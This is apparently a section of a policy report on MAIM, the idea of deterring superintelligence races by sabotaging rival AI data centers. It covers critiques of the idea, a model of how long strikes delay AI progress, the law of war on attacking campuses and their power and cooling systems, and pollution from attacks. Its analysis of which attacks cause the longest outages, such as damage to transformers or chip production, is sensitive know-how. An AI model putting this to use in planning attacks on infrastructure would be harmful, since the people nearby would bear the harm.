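AI improves gradually, without a signal as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a country could keep advancing in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. They also doubt that sabotage would succeed, because companies can rebuild data centers and move training to other facilities. A country that attacks also risks a much larger war. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might fear that risk more than the chance of American dominance.

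Public opinion and custom also discourage such attacks. Governments treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM would work only if those attitudes changed a lot. The strikes of 2026 may have made attacks on data centers less unthinkable, but they took place in wars that had already begun, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would start a war over an AI project.

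A rival also has to know when to act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes two possible mistakes. A country might see another stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack without cause. Or it might miss a new model design that matters more than the number of chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing than comparable American ones.

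Satellite images can reveal roughly how much computing power a campus has, but not whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A campus could switch from one to the other without any visible construction.

Arnold worries most about the pressure to strike first. If each government fears that the other is close to a breakthrough and may attack, waiting for better information starts to look dangerous. Spying could provide that information, but it could also help the spying country catch up, which would give its rival another reason for secrecy.

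*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that part of the proposal is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip production or the concentration of computing in data centers, because both are easier to monitor. Drawing the line there would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

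### What the reply concedes

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect fully automated AI research, the activity they most want to deter, to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact red line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid must be to provoke a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down.

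They also say sabotage doesn't have to be traceable. A government may hesitate to start a project that somebody will probably disrupt, even if it could never prove who did it. This is a reasonable answer to one objection, but it makes another problem worse. If nobody admits responsibility, the victim can't be sure what it has to stop doing to avoid the next attack, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

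They concede more on whether sabotage can stop a determined rival. They say that the approach is useful even if the rival carries on, since it would have to spend money on protection, might choose safer research methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. That goal is more modest than preventing superintelligence and easier to defend, but it makes the length of the delay important. The rival's leaders may accept a delay of a few months, whereas a delay of several years would give both sides more time and more reason to negotiate.

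### A model of the delay

In 2026, a researcher tried to estimate that delay, starting from the amount of effective computing that a given level of AI would require. Effective computing is the number of calculations the chips perform, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. If better methods halve the calculations needed for the same result, the same chips count for twice as much. The researcher then combined a forecast of worldwide computing capacity with Epoch AI's data on existing sites, and used a separate model of software progress in which more computing leads to faster improvements.

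The model estimates how long the target would be delayed if an attack removed some of the computing capacity. The researcher varied how much capacity the attack destroyed, whether it also interrupted chip production, whether it was a single event or continued for years, and whether the government pooled the surviving computers afterward.

In the most limited scenarios, the attacker destroys either existing data centers or the means of producing chips. Losing existing data centers has very little effect on the overall timeline, even when a country loses 90 percent of its computing. Interrupting chip production can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early, before the country has installed most of the chips it will need. In the medium scenario, the attacker does both, which mainly keeps the effect from fading as quickly. In the most extreme scenario, the attacker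 also destroys most new capacity as it comes into service, and the delay becomes much longer.

It may seem strange that losing 90 percent of a country's computers would matter so little, but growth explains most of it. Suppose a country has one unit of computing capacity and plans to double it every year. An attack leaves it with 0.1 units, and construction continues as planned:

| Time after the attack | Planned capacity | Actual capacity | Share of the plan |
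|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.1 | 55% |
| 2 years | 4 | 3.1 | 78% |
| 3 years | 8 | 7.1 | 89% |

The country regains its old capacity in about 11 months. It never makes up the 0.9 units it lost, but they become a shrinking share of the total.

An attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most three years in every scenario. Across the whole model, the researcher suggests thinking of such attacks as a delay of about one to five years. A country willing to keep going still reaches its goal eventually.

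Pooling the surviving computers can shorten the delay further. In the model, the government gives nine tenths of the remaining capacity, and of everything built later, to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research and development. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium scenario. After a more limited attack, the leading company can end up with more computing capacity than it would have had without the attack.

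For example, if the leading company has a quarter of a country's computing capacity and an attack destroys half of the total, pooling gives the company 90 percent of what remains. That is 45 percent of the original total, or 1.8 times what the company had before. It would have less than before only if the attack destroyed more than about 72 percent of the country's capacity.

Pooling would be harder in practice than in the model. The surviving chips would be spread across many sites, made by different manufacturers and set up for different software. A single training run could use them efficiently only with loosely synchronized methods such as DiLoCo. Research also includes many smaller experiments, which are much easier to divide among sites. The government would also have to take the computers away from their current customers, including businesses that depend on AI to operate. A country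 at war might accept the severe disruption this would cause.

### What the model assumes about damage and investment

The model treats lost computing as destroyed, but most of the power and cooling failures described in earlier sections disabled the chips without ruining them. If the missing 0.9 units in the doubling example were only disabled and returned after a year, the country would then have the planned 2 units instead of 1.1. It would have lost a year of work on those chips, but its capacity would be back on plan. In this respect, the model probably overstates the delay from attacks that leave many of the chips intact.

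A disabled campus may take much longer than a year to return, though, if it needs new transformers, which come from the same factories that supply new campuses. Each replacement sent to a damaged site may therefore delay a new campus. The model leaves out this effect because it assumes that construction continues on schedule. Moving the surviving chips would only partly solve the problem, because they would take up sites planned for newer chips. Damage to power equipment could therefore slow the growth of a country's computing capacity even if hardly any chips were lost.

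A loss of investment might delay recovery by more than the damage itself. The researcher expects attacks to discourage private funding for data centers, and acknowledges that the results apply to a government that pays whatever it takes to keep building. The reported revision of the plans around Stargate UAE is an early sign of this risk. If all construction in the doubling example stopped for a year after the attack, the country would need 23 months instead of 11 to regain its old capacity.

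The assumption about software could matter even more. In the model, AI increasingly speeds up its own development, so a country with fewer chips can still make rapid progress by using them better. If software improves more slowly than the model assumes, the lost computing will be harder to make up for. The model also leaves out the deaths of researchers, the loss of data and the wider effects of a war, any of which could slow AI development even if the computers survived.

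Nobody can test the three-year figure against a real case, and it depends on forecasts that may be wrong. There are stronger reasons to expect that attacks would delay AI development rather than stop it permanently. Any country that can still get chips, electricity and money can rebuild, and the knowledge of how to train models survives the loss of a building. Keeping such a country from rebuilding would take years of continued attacks, which would amount to a long war.

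The time gained might also be hard to use well. Supporters of a slowdown want more time to make AI safe and to negotiate, but after an attack the victim would probably move its AI work into protected military sites, share less information and concentrate on weapons. Three years of delay under those conditions would do much less for safety than three years of agreed restraint.

### Whether a reversible outage makes a better threat

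An attacker who wants to avoid a larger war might threaten to disable a campus rather than destroy it. In MIRI's framework for deterrence, a threat works only if the other side believes that the attacker is able and willing to carry it out, and if the harm outweighs what the other side hopes to gain. A threat to cause a limited outage is easier to believe because the outage is less likely to provoke massive retaliation, but it would also do less harm and so be less likely to outweigh that gain.

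Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival would carry out an attack that delays its project by 24 months, and a 50 percent chance that it would carry out one that causes a six-month delay:

0.10 × 24 months = 2.4 months

0.50 × 6 months = 3 months

On these hypothetical figures, the milder threat has the larger expected effect. Neither threat would deter a government that believes superintelligence will bring it permanent security. MIRI makes this point about sabotage in general. If a government expects to gain world dominance, the threat of delay may not be enough, and the attacker would have to threaten something beyond the AI project, which would bring back the danger of a major war.

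Still, a short delay could matter a great deal if the race is close. A six-month outage could erase a country's six-month lead if its rival kept working and the leading country couldn't move the project elsewhere. The leading country might also retaliate by attacking its rival's data centers, which would leave both with less computing power and neither with a clear advantage.

Delaney adds that starting with minor sabotage shows what a country objects to and leaves time for talks before anyone takes a more dangerous step. But repeated small attacks may become routine. In the strategy exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. Such games show how people reason about the problem, but they are weak evidence of what real governments would do.

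The difference between disabling and destroying a campus is also of limited use to an attacker. A campus that loses its transformers keeps its chips but may stay closed for years, so its owner would hardly regard the outage as reversible. The attacker cannot end the outage as part of a deal, as a government can lift sanctions, because only repair crews and manufacturers can restore the equipment. Damage can also spread, as the Strasbourg fire did, so an attacker who intends a limited outage may destroy the chips by accident, and the victim may never believe that it was an accident.

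A threat meant to be mild could provoke the same response as a severe one, because the victim would have to decide how to react within hours or days, long before it knew which chips still worked. The law of war would restrict both attacks that disable a campus and attacks that destroy it.

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, have looked for ways to reduce the temptation to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough that a conflict would not seriously interrupt its progress. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

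Resilience weakens MAIM, which depends on each side being able to disrupt the other. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney therefore advises governments that prefer MAIM to build data centers far from cities and military sites and to avoid the very highest level of cybersecurity. Delaney advises governments that would rather race to strengthen their data centers and invest in training across several sites.

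A deep underground complex for secret AI research might well alarm a rival, but a spare transformer or a fire wall should alarm it much less, because campus owners also need these for ordinary accidents. Such measures could shorten an outage from years to months, which would make an attack less rewarding. They would do little to hide a project or shield it from every form of pressure, so they should be acceptable even to governments that want to keep some ability to stop each other.

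## What the law of war says about halls and support systems

Under the law of war, a campus that serves only commercial customers is normally a civilian site, and armies may not attack it. If a chip hall does military work, the hall and the support systems that keep it running can become lawful targets. Even then, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians, and striking a substation that also supplies a town can do more of that harm than striking the hall.

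These rules apply once states are fighting. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, so a government that bombed a rival's AI project in peacetime would also have to justify starting a conflict.

### Two conditions for a lawful target

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 52(2) limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies only if it meets two conditions. It must make an "effective contribution" to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must bring the attacker a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Neutralization can mean stopping an object from working, so the test also covers an attack that disables a campus without destroying it.

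Whether a data center is a military objective usually depends on its current use or its intended future use, which the law calls "purpose". Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that the threshold for an effective contribution to military action is fairly low. A data center that processes military intelligence would meet it, while one that stored only park rangers' personnel records would not. The second condition, that attacking the data center must offer a military advantage, is harder to meet because the advantage has to be concrete rather than speculative, though it need not be immediate.

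Lawyers disagree about how closely an object must be linked to the fighting to count as a military objective. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual says the object's contribution to military action need not be direct, but a study group of the International Law Association asks for a close connection to the fighting. A campus that trains a general-purpose model, which an army might later adapt, would be easier to call a military objective under the American wording.

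Article 52(3) requires an attacker that doubts whether a normally civilian object is in military use to presume that it is not. The attacker must also do everything feasible to check before it strikes. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) points out that checking is difficult with cloud services, because providers move work between sites and outsiders can't see what a given building is processing. That difficulty doesn't permit an attacker to guess. Iranian state television said the strikes on Amazon were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy forces, but an army may not attack a building to find out what it does.

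### States outside the treaty

The protocol has 175 parties, including China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. These six states must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they regard them as legally binding.

Most of the relevant legal tests are part of customary law. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the ban on attacking civilian objects, the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions all bind Iran, Israel and the United States. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in a legal handbook from a NATO-linked cyber defense center, some states outside the treaty expressly accept the treaty's definition of a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers that definition binding in civil wars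 too. The largest AI campuses are in the United States, which is outside the treaty, so their legal protection rests mainly on customary law.

### Commercial campuses and military work

In Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt say that a commercial campus is a lawful target only if that particular site serves the military or is almost certain to do so later. It isn't enough that the owner sells computing to an army. They found no public evidence that any armed force used the Amazon sites Iran struck. US rules generally require government data to stay in the United States or on military premises, unless an official authorizes an exception. If the sites had no current or planned military use, the strikes were unlawful.

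Having trained a model that the military now uses isn't enough to make a data center a lawful target either. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting law professor at Harvard, about an American data center whose chips had helped build an AI model that US forces reportedly used against Iran. He said the site's status would depend on the facts at the time of the attack. It could become a target if it were still improving the model for military operations.

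Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, take a broader view of future use in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract for military use can be enough to show what an enemy intends, and that exceptionally powerful computers might qualify as targets because an army could use them for battlefield simulations. Almost every AI campus has such computers, so this reading could expose much of a country's AI industry to attack. Alcala and Nasu add that nobody should presume such a site is a target and that the military advantage must still be definite. Klonowska and Schmitt's demand for near certainty fits better with the presumption of civilian status, which would mean little if computing power alone could overcome it.

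The broader reading would also help a government that wanted to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The government could argue that the campus had a future military purpose, but it would still have to show a definite advantage from stopping a system that didn't yet exist and might never work as feared.

Many sites could do both civilian and military work. The law has no category between civilian object and military objective, and the prevailing view is that military use of part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. The law is less clear for a campus with eight separate halls. Additional Protocol I forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a populated area as one, and states disagree about the status of civilian buildings inside a military base. If only one hall does military work, the owner has a good argument that the other seven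 remain civilian.

Backups cause another disagreement:

- Alcala and Nasu say that the loss of a server may offer no definite advantage if the same data or computing power is available elsewhere.
- Klonowska and Schmitt say that some advantage remains, but that it is smaller and therefore justifies less harm to civilians.
- UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, says the assessment must ignore backups.

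UNIDIR's position is hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording, because working backups are surely part of "the circumstances ruling at the time". Under either of the other readings, an owner gains some legal protection if it can move its work elsewhere.

### Applying the test to support systems

Alcala and Nasu consider a data center's buildings and support systems separately from its servers. A UPS or cooling plant is unlikely to be a military objective by nature, but it can become one through use if it keeps military computing running. A cooling plant that serves only commercial halls should stay civilian. If one central plant serves every hall, military work in any of them could put the whole plant at risk. Separate plants make it easier to keep military and civilian equipment apart.

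A substation's status depends on the same facts. If it supplies a commercial campus and a town, it is civilian. If the campus does military work, the substation contributes to that work, but attacking it offers a definite military advantage only if that work would suffer. A second grid connection or an on-site power plant could keep the computers running, so the attacker would gain little or nothing.

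A substation that supplies a town can still be a military objective. Suppose it delivers 1,000 megawatts to the campus and 50 megawatts to the town, enough for around 50,000 homes. The town takes less than 5 percent of the power but could lose its entire supply. The attacker has to count that loss at the next stage, when deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

### Proportionality and precautions

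The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, not how the attack turned out. The rule gives no formula for comparing lives with military advantage, so two careful commanders could reach different answers.

The United States and Israel treat an indivisible military objective as military throughout, so they leave damage to its civilian parts out of the proportionality assessment, while the ICRC includes it. If a hall holds $4 billion of racks and a tenth of them do military work, an attacker that could identify the civilian racks would have to count the expected damage to $3.6 billion of civilian property on the ICRC's view, but not on the American and Israeli view. Under both views, physical harm to homes and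 hospitals beyond the substation counts, because they are not part of it.

An attacker must also take all feasible precautions. It must choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, and give a warning if circumstances permit. The ICRC notes that what counts as feasible remains controversial, since urgency and the available weapons affect what a commander can do.

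Defenders must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks, which can include keeping military computing away from civilian services. South Korea built a separate data center for its armed forces. Other options are to keep military servers in separate modules, or at least out of buildings that support banks and hospitals. Israel has defended its use of commercial clouds by saying they offer capabilities its own data centers can't match. That may limit how much separation is feasible, but a government that mixes military and civilian computing exposes its civilians to more risk. An attacker must still follow the law of war if the defender fails to take these precautions.

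### Whether attacking support systems is more humane

When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one whose attack it expects to endanger civilian lives and property least. It is the only rule in this group that the United States has openly refused to accept as customary law. Just Security's *The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection* criticizes the 2015 edition of the Defense Department's manual, since revised, for taking that position. That edition cited only a 1991 statement by the US Army in support. The ICRC considers the rule customary, and the military manuals of Britain, France, Canada, Australia and others include it.

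In the article's example, an army can stop the same weapons shipments by destroying either of two roads. One runs through a city, where the attack would kill at least ten civilians, and the other runs through empty countryside. The American position still allows the army to choose the city road if ten deaths would not be excessive. It is hard to see a good reason for this rule.

If a campus does military work, attacking its support systems might seem preferable to attacking its halls. Losing a substation used only by the campus might stop the same work with less danger to the technicians inside the halls. These technicians normally count as civilians. UNIDIR raises the possibility that some could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, but leaves open whether running a mixed-use site would be enough. A fire in a hall can also destroy civilian data along with the chips.

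The ICRC's view strengthens this argument because it counts damage to civilian servers in the hall, while the American and Israeli view weakens it by giving that damage no legal weight. The two targets must also offer a similar military advantage. Destroying the chips and cutting their power might offer a similar advantage if the attacker needs to stop the work for a month, but perhaps not if the owner could reconnect the campus within days.

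The result can reverse when a campus shares systems with a town. The accidental fire at the North Hyde substation cut off power to more than 70,000 customers. Without electricity, water pumps and traffic lights stop, and people who rely on medical equipment at home are in danger. Hospitals have generators, but a campus running on diesel would compete with them for fuel. The town might get temporary transformers within days while the campus waited years, because the town needs far less power. Even so, those days without power could harm civilians more than the loss of a hall that served no essential customers.

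Water creates a similar problem. Cooling towers for a gigawatt campus can evaporate 36,000 cubic meters a day, and some of that may come from the same waterworks that supplies homes. Article 54 prohibits attacks on drinking-water installations for the purpose of denying people water. An attacker could claim that it only wanted to stop the cooling, so this ban might not rule out the attack, but proportionality would still apply. Article 54 also prohibits any attack expected to leave civilians so short of water that they have to move, even if the installation directly supports military action. A campus with dry coolers and its own small water supply would largely avoid this risk to its neighbors.

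Article 56 gives nuclear power stations, but not gas plants, special protection from attacks that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The same protection covers other military objectives nearby, which could include a campus built beside a reactor. It can end if the station or the campus regularly gives significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

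So whether attacking support systems is more humane depends on the site. The claim is most plausible if the equipment serves only the campus, and weakest if homes and hospitals depend on the same connection.

### How far indirect effects count

An attacker must count indirect harm if it is foreseeable and leads to death, injury or physical damage. For example, a patient's foreseeable death counts if the attack caused it by cutting power to a hospital. Losing data can have the same result. SMEX, a digital rights organization, warns that hospitals without access to patient records could make medication errors or miss surgeries.

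Mere inconvenience to civilians doesn't count in the proportionality calculation. In Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts. An attacker could ignore that unless it eventually led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. On this reading, much of the disruption that Gulf residents noticed in March wouldn't count.

Lawyers disagree about whether a system that stops working without physical damage counts as harmed, and about whether data is an object. If data is an object, an attacker has to count the expected destruction of customers' files. Otherwise, the attacker counts only the broken drives and any physical harm that the missing files later cause. The narrower view gives commanders a clearer rule, but it counts the loss of a replaceable drive while excluding the loss of the only copy of a company's records.

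The duty is also limited to harm the attacker can foresee. An attacker may have no way of knowing which hospitals use a particular data center, and the provider can move the hospitals' computing to another site. The effects of cutting off electricity or water are easier to predict because these utilities serve a known area. An attacker that cuts off a town's power would therefore find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen the harm than one that interrupts a cloud service.

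### Pollution that few people have measured

Smoke and spilled chemicals from a damaged campus can also harm its neighbors. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (Conflict and Environment Observatory, October 2026) describes these risks as poorly understood. It cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17. News coverage had focused on lost services rather than pollution, although many data centers are in populated areas.

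An attack that cuts off a campus's grid power but spares its halls could pollute the surrounding air for as long as the backup diesel generators run. The environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich relays a case from Leesburg, Virginia, where a Microsoft data center lost its substation for a week in June 2025 and ran 62 diesel generators. The state regulator fined the company $2.4 million for exceeding its limits on fuel use and emissions, including soot and nitrogen oxides. Microsoft disputed the first estimates, but measurements from the exhaust stacks still showed violations. The hypothetical gigawatt campus described earlier has 334 generators, more than five times as many as the Leesburg site ran.

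Diesel can also spill. In another case Brockovich describes, about 5,000 gallons leaked from a data center's storage tank into a creek in Secaucus, New Jersey. A gigawatt campus with fuel for 72 hours would store about a thousand times that amount, though in many separate tanks.

The danger a fire would pose to neighbors is harder to assess because it would depend on what burned, for how long, and which way the wind blew. Burning lithium-ion batteries can give off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, and burning circuit boards and cables can release metals and other poisons. Water from fire hoses may carry some of this into drains and soil. Food & Water Watch (2026), a US campaign group, warns that data-center fires could release toxic vapors.

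Refrigerants and other coolants raise a longer-term concern because some contain PFAS, a family of more than 15,000 synthetic chemicals, many of which break down very slowly. The International Fire and Safety Journal's *Report says data centres may add to PFAS pollution pressures* summarizes an analysis that found PFAS in cooling systems, chips and fire suppressants. Incineration can spread PFAS into the air or leave them in the ash, according to Food & Water Watch, so a data-center fire might do the same.

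How much PFAS a campus holds depends on its design. An expert quoted by Air Quality News says that many of the liquids used to immerse servers are mostly PFAS. AI halls with cold plates generally circulate water and propylene glycol instead, but their chillers may still contain fluorinated refrigerants. *PFAS Data Centers Face New Cooling Risks* (Jones, 2026) relays a report that PFAS releases from US data centers remain unknown because no federal or state rule requires operators to test for them. Without measurements from before an attack, investigators would struggle to tell how much of the contamination around a bombed site came from the attack.

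The protocol's rule on the environment, Article 55, covers only damage that is widespread, long-term and severe, and a fire at one campus would probably fall short of that. The proportionality rule has no such threshold, so an attacker has to count the injuries it expects smoke to cause among people living nearby, but it has very little data for estimating their number.
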